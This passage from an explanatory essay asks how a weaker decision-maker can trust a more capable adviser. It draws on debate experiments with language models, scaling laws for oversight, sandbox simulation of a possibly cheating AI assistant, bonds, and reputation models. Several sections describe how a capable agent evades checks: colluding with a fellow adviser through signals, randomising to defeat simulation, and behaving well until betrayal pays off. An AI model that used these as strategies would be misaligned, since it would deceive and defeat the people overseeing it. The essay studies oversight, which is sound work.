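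Yet neither has a firm reason to do so. Doctor A never earns anything by saying "treatment", so in any one month he does at least as well by saying "healthy", and Doctor B does at least as well by saying "treatment". If both reason this way, they never agree and never earn anything. Over many months both would gain by taking turns, and they could let her actual health decide whose turn it is, because both can observe it.

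But the doctors can earn as much without reporting honestly. If both always report the opposite of what they find, they still agree every month. They could also skip examining the patient and say "healthy" in odd months and "treatment" in even ones. Forbidding them to talk wouldn't reliably prevent this, because they can communicate through the payments. When Doctor A says "healthy" and receives no fee, he knows that Doctor B said "treatment". Their interests conflict over whose turn it is, but both lose when they disagree, so they share an interest in a deal at her expense.

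The doctors who report the opposite of the truth do her less lasting harm than the ones who alternate, whose verdicts contain no information however she reads them. Once she knows that doctors are reporting the opposite, she can reverse their verdicts and be perfectly informed. If an illness ever became obvious even to her, she could learn from that one month whether to reverse them. This gets harder with more possible verdicts. Doctors can consistently assign five diagnoses to five illnesses in 120 ways, only one of which is correct, and doctors who all followed any one of the other 119 would agree with each other just as often.

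So she might have only one doctor examine her, and hire a detective to study his past verdicts and predict the next one. The detective earns the fee if the prediction is right, and the doctor earns it if the prediction is wrong. A doctor who always says "treatment", or who alternates, will soon lose the fee because the detective will see the pattern. The best the doctor can do is be unpredictable and earn the fee half the time. He can do that by reporting her health, which is unpredictable and which he can see but the detective can't.

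He can earn just as much by reporting its opposite, or by ignoring her and tossing a coin. One way to deal with the coin toss is to make the detective an exact copy of the doctor. The copy would then reproduce any procedure the doctor might use to invent random-looking verdicts. This makes some sense for computer programs, which usually calculate their "random" numbers, but it does not help if the doctor tosses a real coin.

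A worse problem arises when illness is rare. Suppose she is ill in one month out of ten. If the doctor tells the truth, the detective can always predict "healthy" and be right 90% of the time, so the doctor earns the fee in only one month out of ten. If he tossed a coin instead, he would earn it in five on average. He now earns more by lying, because the rule rewards verdicts the detective fails to predict, and true verdicts are easy to predict when she is usually healthy.

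### Debates before a weaker judge

Even if advisers are independent and have opposed interests, the farmer benefits only if she can follow the point they disagree on. Several experiments have tested how well a weaker judge does this.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people difficult questions about stories they could not read. In debates, two experts who could read the story argued for different answers. In consultancies, a single expert argued for one answer, which was correct half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were shorter. In debates between people, 46% of the judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, whereas in consultancies with a human expert, 52% came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence. More skilful experts should make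 fewer mistakes when arguing honestly and cause more errors by obscuring evidence.

If these rates held on the farm, the farmer would accept 84% of superior plans and 16% of self-serving ones after hearing a debate. With her trust at 0.6, 10 to gain and 20 to lose, the debate would be worth about 3.8 on average, roughly the same as the imperfect test that nobody had gamed. Hearing one persuasive engineer, which would make her judgments 74% accurate, would be worth about 2.4. Both are better than refusing every plan, but accuracy on a reading test probably overstates how well she would judge a flood plan.

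Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as the debaters, again with a text that the judges could not see. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges became more accurate when the experimenters made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for example by having a debater draft several arguments and use the one that another model rated most convincing. This is encouraging because extra persuasiveness could have helped liars the most. When the debaters are equally able, the honest one can gain more from being persuasive because the text supports its answer.

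In both experiments the judges lacked information, but they could reason well about a passage once somebody quoted it to them. The farmer lacks information too, but she also cannot do the hydraulics. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where the weaker judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less able. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. So there is good evidence that rival advisers can make up for a judge's lack of information, but much weaker evidence that they can make up for a lack of ability.

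A judge may also hold firm opinions of her own. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or only one. Debate improved their accuracy more than the single adviser did, by 4% to 10%. It also helped people who started out sceptical of the mainstream view, though less than it helped those who accepted it.

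The size of the advisers' advantage seems to matter a great deal. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. For a 400-point gap in general ability, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games, including one about finding backdoors hidden in computer code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. These estimates come from a fitted model, so they are less direct evidence than the judges' scores, but they suggest that debate works better than the alternatives when the gap is large, though it is still far from safe.

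In 2023, members of the website LessWrong began to play Deception Chess, which tests the farmer's position on a small scale. A weak player faced a stronger opponent and took advice from three people who were much better at chess than he was. One adviser was trying to help him win and the other two were trying to make him lose, but he did not know which was which. He could not safely follow the majority, because the two deceivers could support each other's suggestions.

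The player had to judge the advisers by their arguments, and how well he could do this depended on the position. If the honest adviser can show that a suggested move loses the queen in two moves, the player can check this on the board and has reason to distrust whoever suggested it. If the dispute is about whether giving up a pawn now will help twenty moves later, he can't check either side's analysis, and a deceiver can explain the bad move as fluently as the honest adviser explains the good one. A competent deceiver will therefore recommend moves whose flaws the player can't see. The members played only a handful of informal games, too few to show how often this kind of deception works.

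## Judging the adviser by incentives, costly signals and design

A chess player who cannot follow his advisers' analysis could still ask what each of them stands to gain if he loses. Similarly, the farmer can ask how much the engineer would earn from the loop and how much from a plain ditch. She doesn't need to understand hydraulics to ask this, and she may be able to change what he would earn from each before he starts designing.

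### Prices that remove the motive

After a repair, a motorist can tell whether her car runs, but not whether it needed the new engine she paid for or only some oil. Darby and Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973 for services where the buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether she needed what she got. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways to cheat her. The garage can do too little and leave the car broken, do more than the car needs, or do the small repair and bill her for the large one.

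In a Swiss study, the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. This suggests that surgeons oversell surgery to patients who can't judge whether they need it, although doctors might also choose fewer operations for other reasons.

Suppose a small repair costs the garage 2 and a large one costs it 6. A working car is worth 10 to the customer, and half of all broken cars need the large repair. She can see which repair the garage did, for instance by asking for the old parts, but not which one her car needed. If the garage charges 6 for the small repair and 10 for the large one, it earns 4 either way, so it has no motive to oversell or to skimp. Any other gap between the two prices makes one repair more profitable.

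| Price of small repair | Price of large repair | Profit on small | Profit on large | What the garage does | Customer's average gain | Garage's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 4 | The repair she needs | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | Always the large one | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Always the small one | 2 | 1 |

The customer does equally well under all three price lists, but the garage does best under the first. A customer who knows the garage's costs can work out from its prices what it will do, and she will pay only what that is worth to her. The garage therefore bears the cost of unnecessary or useless repairs, and it gains by choosing prices that keep it honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove this for customers who all have the same needs and stay for the repair after the diagnosis. They suggest that garages that set standard times for each job and charge one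 hourly rate may be an example.

This works only if the customer knows what each repair costs the garage, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. They also assume that a seller who earns the same either way will do the right repair. Equal profit removes the seller's reason to cheat but gives him no reason to be careful, the same problem as paying the Greedy Doctor a flat fee.

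On the farm, the engineer would profit more from the loop even if every plan paid him the same fee, because he also earns from the mill. If the loop would bring him 10 that way, the farmer would have to pay him 10 more for a ditch than for the loop to equalize his profit. She can do this only if she knows about the mill and everything else he might gain from. The extra 10 is also as much as a superior plan is worth to her.

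Another solution is liability, which here means the garage must get the car running. It then can't do too small a repair, and an unnecessary large repair would cost it an extra 4 with no gain. The garage will do the right repair and bill everyone for the large one. Customers expect this, so in theory liability works as well as letting them see which repair the garage did.

### Sellers who could cheat

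Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested both solutions on 936 students, using the costs and values above. Groups of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds. Each seller posted a price for each repair, and each customer decided whether to trade. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

The experiment tested all 16 combinations of four conditions. Sellers were either liable or free to skimp, and they either had to charge for the repair they did (verifiability) or could charge for the other one. Customers either could or could not recognise sellers they had met before, and they either faced one random seller or chose among all four. The table shows the results when customers met one seller at random and could not recognise him. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

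| Protection | Customers who traded | Efficiency | Customers needing the large repair who got the small one | Customer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 2.12 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | 2.37 |

The theory predicted that nobody would trade without protection, and that either liability or verifiability alone would make the market fully efficient. Liability came close to doing so, but verifiability had almost no effect, and customers without liability would have earned more by staying out of the market.

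One reason is that sellers who had to charge for the repair they did set equal-profit prices only about 4% of the time. They most often set prices of 6 for a small repair and 8 for a large one, which earned them 4 and 2 respectively, so they gained by skimping. Dulleck and colleagues think sellers chose these prices because they would have split the gains equally if the sellers had been honest.

Equal profit did not guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earned 2 from either repair. A customer who needed the small repair would gain 6 from it, but under verifiability alone sellers gave such customers the large one 38% of the time, which cut their gain to 2. Dulleck and colleagues explain this by arguing that some sellers dislike earning less than their customers, and when profits are equal, sellers can act on that dislike without losing money. The 38% figure comes from few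 cases because sellers rarely set these prices, but it shows how much the theory depends on its assumption about what sellers do when both repairs are equally profitable.

However, 27% of the sellers with no restrictions gave their customers the right repair in every round. Some people behave well without any incentive, so the farmer needn't start with no trust.

Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought more customers into the market, but it did not reduce skimping overall. When customers could recognise sellers and had no other protection, trade rose from 45% to 63%, but sellers skimped about as often as before. Customers remembered only their own dealings, so this was a weak test of reputation as an incentive.

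The farmer should therefore prefer an engineer paid by results to one who only itemises his work. But in the experiment, liability was perfect because the computer did not let sellers skimp. Dulleck and colleagues note that a court often can't tell whether a treatment succeeded, and that success may also depend on what the customer does. If the field floods next spring, the engineer can blame freak rain or a gate the farmer left shut.

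### Signals that are too expensive to fake

If the farmer can't change the engineer's incentives, she may be able to set a test that only an engineer who shares her goal would be willing to pass. In Spence's standard 1973 model of such signals, employers can't see how productive a job applicant is. Suppose a less able worker is worth 1 to an employer and an able one is worth 2. A course of length y takes effort equivalent to losing y in pay for the less able worker and y/2 for the able one. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has completed a course of length 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. The able worker takes the course because it raises his pay by 1 for effort equivalent to 0.75. The less able worker doesn't, because his effort would be equivalent to 1.5. Employers can therefore tell the two apart, even if the course teaches nothing. Any course length between 1 and 2 would also separate them.

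The course distinguishes the two workers because one finds it harder than the other. If both found it equally hard and gained the same from it, both would take it or neither would. The farmer wants to distinguish engineers by their goals, so she needs a signal that a self-serving engineer would have to give up more to send than one who shares her goals.

The difference in cost between the two engineers may have to be large, because the self-serving one often gains more from being accepted. Suppose the farmer's fee is worth 4 to either engineer and the mill is worth a further 6 to the self-serving one. If the farmer demanded a survey that cost each of them 5, only the self-serving engineer would stay. She needs a signal that costs the shared-goal engineer less than 4 and the self-serving one more than 10.

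She might ask for a written account that fits twenty years of flood records and answers every question her cousin can think of. An engineer who shares her goal only has to write down what he knows, which takes him 2 units of effort. A self-serving engineer would have to invent a story that fits all the records, which would take him 12, so he doesn't try.

But if he is three times as able, inventing the story costs him only 4, so it is worth doing. If the farmer knew that every engineer was this able, she could ask for three times as much, because honest engineers would find it easier too. But she doesn't know this, and meeting the tougher demand would cost an honest engineer of ordinary ability 6, which is more than his fee. No single demand can exclude the brilliant fraud without also excluding the ordinary honest engineer. In Spence's model, ability makes the signal easier to produce, which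 is why the signal reveals ability. The farmer wants to learn about the engineer's goals, and ability makes the signal easier for a fraud to fake.

She should therefore look for a signal that greater ability does not make easier to send. For example, she could ask the engineer to sign a contract under which no water from the loop may ever reach the mill. The self-serving engineer loses 6 by signing, however able he is, while the shared-goal engineer loses nothing. The self-serving engineer might still sign for the fee, but he would no longer have the mill as a reason to mislead her. Again, this deals only with the interests she knows about.

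### A bond the adviser can lose

The farmer could ask the engineer to deposit a bond with a third party, who pays it out if she proves that he betrayed her. She should not hold the money herself, because she would then gain by accusing him falsely.

Suppose an adviser would gain 10 by betraying his client, who would catch him one time in five. If he forfeits a bond when caught, betrayal would lose him a fifth of the bond on average, so the bond must exceed 50 to make betrayal unprofitable. In general, the bond must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If the client would catch him only one time in a hundred, it would have to exceed 1,000, and no bond deters a betrayal that nobody can recognise afterwards.

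Honest plans sometimes fail in ways that look like betrayal. If that happens 5% of the time, an honest engineer who deposits a bond of 50 expects to lose 2.5. A self-serving engineer expects to lose 10 on the same bond, so it still works as a signal. The honest engineer will want the 2.5 added to his fee, which the farmer can afford if the bond keeps out the self-serving engineers, because each plan she accepts then gains her 10.

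This bond is just large enough to deter someone who would take the job only to betray her, but it may not keep an engineer who already has the job honest. He has a 5% risk of losing the bond even if he is honest, so betrayal raises his risk by only 15 percentage points. To deter betrayal in this case, the bond must exceed 10/0.15, or about 67, and an honest engineer then expects to lose about 3.3.

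He also has to have the money. An honest engineer with no savings can't deposit 67, while the miller might lend it to a dishonest one.

### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre minister

These calculations assume that an engineer's ability doesn't affect his risk of being caught, but an able engineer can choose when to cheat. Suppose the farmer would detect betrayal 2% of the time on half of her jobs, such as those deep underground, and 38% of the time on the rest. An engineer who can't tell the jobs apart faces an average risk of 20%, so a bond just above 50 still deters him. One who can tell them apart will cheat only when the risk is 2%, so deterring him takes a bond above 500. An honest engineer would then expect to lose 25 to false alarms, which is more than a superior plan is worth to the farmer.

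Rulers face the same difficulty with their ministers. According to the political scientist Gehlbach, *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) presented the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a more competent vizier is better at telling which of the ruler's enemies are strong. This makes him more useful to the ruler, but also better at judging when betraying the ruler would benefit him.

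Suppose half of all plots against a ruler would succeed. A vizier who joins a successful plot gains 10, and one who joins a failed plot loses 15. If he can't tell strong plots from weak ones, joining is worth 5 − 7.5 = −2.5 on average, so he stays loyal. If he judges plots correctly 80% of the time, joining one that looks strong is worth 8 − 3 = 5 on average, so he joins. He will join plots that look strong if he is right more than 60% of the time. His goals are the same in each case, so a less competent vizier is loyal only because he judges plots poorly. Egorov and Sonin conclude that rulers, especially weak and vulnerable ones, may give up competence for loyalty.

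The ruler could threaten a harsher penalty, but a given penalty also deters a more able vizier less. The penalty for a failed plot must exceed 40 to deter a vizier who is right 80% of the time, and 190 to deter one who is right 95% of the time.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains why dictators prefer incompetent subordinates. An able minister can hope for a post under the next ruler, so a mediocre one has more reason to keep the present ruler in power.

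Choosing loyal subordinates can also increase a ruler's need for loyalty. In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes a ruler less likely to be overthrown but gives him more to lose if he is. He then cares even more about loyalty, and without competent subordinates he makes worse decisions.

The farmer could follow the rulers' example and hire a mediocre engineer who does not know when cheating is safe. If his plans gained her 6 and a bond of 67 kept him honest, she would have about 2.7 left after paying for his false alarms. That is better than refusing everyone, but she would give up the superior plans for which she wanted a more capable adviser. She would also have to be sure he was mediocre, and an able engineer who wanted the job could easily pretend to be.

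### Programs that read each other

Penalties would matter less if the farmer could see directly how the engineer makes decisions. People can't do this with each other, but one computer program can read another's code.

Suppose two people play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program will defect, so the player who switched gets at most 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though they play only once.

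Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace the idea back to the 1980s and note that it is fragile, because both players must submit exactly the same program. A weak agent can check this, since comparing two texts letter by letter takes no understanding. But a more capable adviser is not a copy of the decision-maker. If the farmer insisted on an adviser who thought exactly as she does, the adviser would propose the same ditch she would have planned herself.

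Other programs can cooperate without being identical. Some cooperate if they can prove that the other program will too. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler one that cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two copies meet, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on until one of these runs cooperates outright, which takes about a hundred steps on average. All the earlier runs then copy it. A program that always defects gets barely more than 2 on average against this program.

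To use such a program, a weaker agent must have the stronger agent's actual code and either be able to prove something about it or have enough computing power to run it. The stronger agent must also be able to read the weaker agent's code, since otherwise it has no reason to respond to that code.

### Running the adviser in advance

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one side can inspect the other, and has to pay to do so. In one example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage them. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. But Bobble could have told it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Without more information, Alice should refuse. Bobble then lets her see part of the code, and for $7,000 she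 can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out what it will do.

This does not make Bobble completely honest. If Bobble never cheated, Alice would save the $7,000 cost of simulating and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then gain by cheating. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. At these rates, neither can do better by changing strategy. Blind trust earns Alice 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 (in thousands of dollars), and simulating earns her the same, 0.93 × 25 − 7. Bobble earns 25 by being honest, and by cheating it would earn 150 one time in six, which also averages 25. Both are better off than if Alice refused. There is also an equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice refuses without simulating.

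If the simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would still run it five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and being honest. Bobble would instead cheat only 1% of the time, which would benefit Alice. If the simulation cost more than $20,000, it would not be worth running.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulating a player is easy enough, it can help both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is that the other player doesn't trust them. Simulation can hurt both when cooperation depends on secrecy. In one of their examples, two people could start a business in which one locks up the profits with a password. If the other could simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money, so she would refuse to start the business with him.

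Bobble might also give the assistant a source of randomness that the simulation cannot predict. Alice would then learn only how likely it is to cheat. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines this case. With the numbers above, Alice should trust an assistant that cheats less than 20% of the time. If Bobble expects her to check, it will set the rate just below 20%, which leaves her with almost no gain from trusting it. She can't recover the $7,000 cost of checking, so she does not check.

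A more capable agent is also harder to simulate. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party may supply false code or change it later. They also require that the agent cannot tell the simulation from reality, which they expect to become harder to arrange as AI agents grow more capable.

Alice recognises theft when she sees it, so she only needs to know what the assistant will do. The farmer's problem is more basic, because she cannot judge the engineer's plan even when she sees it. If she could run a perfect copy of the engineer, it would hand her the same drawing of the loop. To learn whether the plan is good for her, she would have to let the copy talk freely to the miller, or also simulate the meadow through several springs.

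### Trusting a stronger mind through its goals

The spectator who expects Deep Blue to win relies on knowing its goal and how well it searches. Fallenstein and Soares call this kind of reasoning *Vingean Reflection* in their 2015 paper of that name. They ask how a machine could be justified in building a successor that reasons better than it does. By Vinge's principle, the machine can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, but it might prove something general about the successor's design. If the successor acts only after proving that the action will serve the original goal, and everything it proves is true, then every action it takes will serve that goal.

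The second supposition raises a logical problem. If the successor uses the same system of proof as the machine that builds it, the builder has to prove that whatever this system proves is true. Löb's theorem (1955) shows that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this about itself in general. If it could, it would be able to prove anything, including falsehoods. A builder that insists on such a proof can therefore approve only successors that use a weaker system of proof than its own, although it wanted a successor that reasons better. Fallenstein and Soares discuss partial solutions.

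The farmer doesn't need a formal proof, since people trust arithmetic without one. But she would need to know that the engineer proposes a plan only if he has good reason to think it will benefit her, and that his reasoning about water is sound. His past work and the opinions of other engineers are evidence about his reasoning. To judge his goals, she has only what he says and does, and the share in the mill. A machine's builder may also be able to examine its design.

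## How repeated dealings build trust and invite betrayal

Ditches silt up and their banks collapse, so the farmer may need an engineer every year. If she keeps hiring the same one, she can judge him by how his earlier plans turned out. In practice, harm can stay hidden for decades or look like bad luck, which makes his record much weaker evidence. But even if she always sees by the following spring whether a plan helped or harmed her, an engineer who means to betray her has a good reason to serve her well first.

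*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) gives an example from the Second World War. German counter-intelligence captured several radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to keep sending reports to Moscow. Some reports were accurate and important, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until a false one could do the most damage. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's leader, who was pretending to cooperate with his captors, warned Moscow.

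### Friends, enemies and changing stakes

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) sets out the standard theory of such behaviour. An adviser is either a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round one of two things is true, and only the adviser knows which. He tells the decision-maker which it is, truthfully or not, and she acts on what she believes. She then learns whether he told the truth. The next question may matter much more or much less.

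The friend is assumed to tell the truth every time, though a real friend might shade his advice to avoid looking like an enemy. Under this assumption, one lie proves that the adviser is an enemy. The person he advises ignores him from then on, so an enemy can exploit her trust only once.

A true answer raises the less capable agent's trust in the more capable one only if an enemy might have lied. If enemies never lied about minor matters, the less capable agent could check any number of such answers without learning whose side the other was on.

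Before each answer, an enemy compares what a lie would gain him now with what her trust could gain him later. He tells the truth while more important questions are still to come, and lies when the present one is important compared with those he still expects. In the last round, he can gain nothing later from her trust, so he lies. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) summarises Sobel as arguing that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and that partnerships last until someone exploits the other's trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same pattern in later work on advisers, and apply similar reasoning to a spy who may have a secret source. The spy avoids using what it knows for a while so that its target will think it ignorant and act more openly.

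The decision-maker also benefits, because even an enemy gives her good advice until he exploits her trust. Sobel's theory therefore helps explain why people enter long-term arrangements without binding contracts, and why some of these arrangements end badly.

### Two jobs for the engineer

Suppose the farmer has one job for the engineer this year and another next year, and she can make this year's job smaller. As before, she gains 10 from a full-stake job if he serves her and loses 20 if he betrays her. At half stake, she gains 5 or loses 10. Her trust is 0.6. A self-serving engineer gains 10 by betraying her at full stake, 5 at half stake, and nothing by serving her. When he serves her, his plan is as good as a shared-goal engineer's. Both the farmer and the engineer have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning they value a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain now.

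If she hires a self-serving engineer next year, he will betray her, because no further job follows. She should therefore hire next year only if her trust has reached her threshold of 2/3.

Suppose this year's job is at half stake. If self-serving engineers always behaved this year, she would learn nothing from a good result. Her trust would stay at 0.6 and she would not hire again, so they would have done better to betray her this year. If they always betrayed her this year, a good result would prove that her engineer shared her goal, and she would hire him again. A self-serving engineer would then do better to behave now and take 10 next year, which is worth 9 to him today, than to take 5 now.

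In equilibrium he therefore behaves some of the time, which turns out to be three times in four. Then

trust after a good result = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 2/3

This is exactly her threshold, so she does equally well whether or not she hires him again. She hires him with probability 5/9. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 × 5/9 = 5 to him, the same as betraying her now, so he has no reason to change his behaviour either.

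This year's job goes well with probability 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 to her on average. Next year's job is worth 0, because either her trust will be at her threshold or she will know that he is self-serving. Her total is 3.5. If she had only one job to offer, she would refuse him and get 0.

If this year's job is at full stake, a self-serving engineer betrays her at once, because he can take 10 now and waiting would bring him a gain worth at most 9 today. This year's job is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to her. But afterwards she knows which kind of engineer she has. With probability 0.6 she hires him again and gains 10 next year, which adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 and brings her total to 3.4.

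The totals are nearly equal, but the gains come in different years. With the half-sized job, she gains this year because even most self-serving engineers do good work on it, but that also means she learns too little to gain anything next year. The full-sized job loses money on average this year but shows her whether she can trust the engineer. It also carries a 40% chance of losing 20, compared with about 17% over both years if she starts with the half-sized job. If she would lose the farm by losing 20, she can't use the full-sized job as a test, because she could learn that the engineer is untrustworthy only after the farm is gone.

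Half is not the best size for the first job. The table gives the results for other sizes, with next year's job always at full stake.

| Stake this year | Self-serving engineer behaves this year | Trust after a good result | Chance she hires him again after a good result | Her average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 0.67 | 28% | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.67 | 56% | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.67 | 89% | 5.6 |
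| 0.95 | Never | 1 | 100% | 3.5 |
| 1 | Never | 1 | 100% | 3.4 |

Below a stake of 0.9, imitation is equally common at every size, so a larger job gives her more good work. Above 0.9, no future gain is worth waiting for, so the imitation stops. Her best choice is just below 0.9, where her total is almost 6.3, but aiming for it is risky. If the engineer is less patient than she thinks, with a discount factor of 0.7, he betrays her immediately at a stake of 0.8, and her total falls from 5.6 to 3.8.

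Very small jobs are poor tests of an adviser's honesty, even when he gives something up to pass them. The psychologist Robert Cialdini described a waiter who would tell the first guest in a large party that the starter she had chosen was not as good as usual that evening, and recommend a cheaper one. This apparent sacrifice led the guests to trust his advice about the wine, and he then recommended the most expensive bottle.

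### Starting small

Knowing whose side an engineer is on is worth much more to the farmer if she will need one every year indefinitely. If she stakes the full amount, a self-serving engineer still betrays her in the first year, because he would rather gain 10 now than 10 later. She loses 2 on average that year, and then has a 0.6 chance of having a good engineer in every later year. Her expected total, after discounting, is 52.

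She can reduce the possible loss by starting with small jobs and making them larger each year. If the self-serving engineer waits a year to betray her, he gains more because the job is larger, but he values a gain a year away at only 0.9 times the same gain today. He will therefore wait if the jobs grow by more than about 11% a year, and betray her at once if they grow more slowly.

Suppose they grow by 10% a year until they reach full stake.

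| Stake in the first year | First year at full stake | Most she can lose | Her average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 20 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 9th | 10 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 16th | 5 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 26th | 2 | 17 |

By starting slowly, she gives up some of her average gain to limit her possible loss. Halving the possible loss lowers her average gain by 7, because she has to hold back a good engineer for eight years. Cutting it to a tenth lowers her average gain by 35, about two thirds of what the relationship was worth.

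She will also find it hard to keep to the plan. If the first small job goes well, she knows that the engineer shares her goal, and she will want to go straight to full stake. But if a self-serving engineer expects this, he will behave in the first year and betray her in the second, when she can lose 20, so she learns nothing from the first job. To learn from it, she has to commit to offering more small jobs even once she has every reason to trust him. Watson wrote two papers in 1999 on starting small when each partner is unsure of the other's intentions. In one, the partners can commit to a schedule, and in the other, they can renegotiate it as they go.

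A gradual schedule also tends to expose the agents with less to gain from betrayal first, while those with more to gain wait for higher stakes. Suppose that serving the farmer costs a self-serving engineer 2 per unit of stake, and that the stakes of her jobs grow by 25% a year. If betrayal would gain him 10 per unit, waiting a year would bring him −2 + 0.9 × 10 × 1.25 = 9.25, so he betrays her at once. If it would gain him 30, waiting would bring him −2 + 0.9 × 30 × 1.25 = 31.75, so he serves her until the jobs stop growing and betrays her then, when the stake is highest.

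Fast growth in the stakes can still be useful if the aim is to keep someone honest rather than to find out who he is. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study an adviser whose stakes may rise over time, as they do for a subordinate who earns promotion. In their model, the adviser's wishes are known and the decision-maker has the hidden motive. For example, a manufacturer recommends prices to a retailer who may have aims of her own. Such a retailer wants accurate advice to use for those aims, but the manufacturer will stop informing her if she openly departs from his wishes. She therefore sometimes follows his wishes now to get good advice later.

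When the possible conflict is large and the retailer's initial reputation is poor, the stakes rise over time in the equilibrium that is best for both her and the manufacturer. A larger conflict makes the stakes start smaller and grow faster, because future gains have to outweigh a stronger temptation. Neither of them wants her motive revealed at the start, because the manufacturer can no longer inform her once it is, and in this model he gains by informing even a retailer with other aims. The farmer is in a different position, because a self-serving engineer could ruin her once the jobs stopped growing.

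### How a small doubt can last for years

So far, the self-serving engineer has gained nothing from good behavior itself, so he delays betrayal only when a bigger prize is coming. If he also values being hired, he may behave well for years even if the stakes never rise. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) used a model of price wars to show that a little uncertainty is enough to produce this behavior.

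A chain store has branches in a hundred towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a shop. A rival who stays out gets 0. One who enters gains 1/2 if the chain shares the market and loses 1/2 if the chain starts a price war. The chain gets more than 1 in a town without a rival, 0 if it shares, and −1 if it fights. It would like to fight the first few rivals to frighten off the others. But in the last town it has nobody left to frighten, so it shares, and the last rival enters. Fighting in the ninety-ninth town then deters nobody either, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, so all hundred rivals enter. The game theorist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox, because most people would expect the chain to fight.

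Kreps and Wilson add a 10% chance that the chain likes price wars. An ordinary chain can then pass for one that does, as long as it never shares a market. If it shared once, every later rival would know it was ordinary and would enter. The ordinary chain is therefore willing to fight in nearly every town, and because rivals know this, the first 97 stay out. The chance needed to keep a rival out halves with each additional town still to come, so with ten towns left, one in a thousand is enough.

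Salonen and Wiberg apply the same reasoning to a board that fills a post one term at a time for five terms. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. An able one is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite policy. The board thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the able candidate shares its goals. If he doesn't, he prefers the opposite policy but also values the post. Each term, he gets 3 if he holds the post and follows his own policy, 2 if he holds it and follows the board's, and 1 if he is out of office and pursues his own.

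The board would choose the dull candidate for a single term, but over five terms it appoints the able one for at least the first four. If he has other goals, he still does what the board wants for the first three terms, then betrays it with probability 1/2 in the fourth and for certain in the fifth if he still has the post. If he serves the board well in the fourth term, its trust in him rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which leaves it indifferent between the two candidates.

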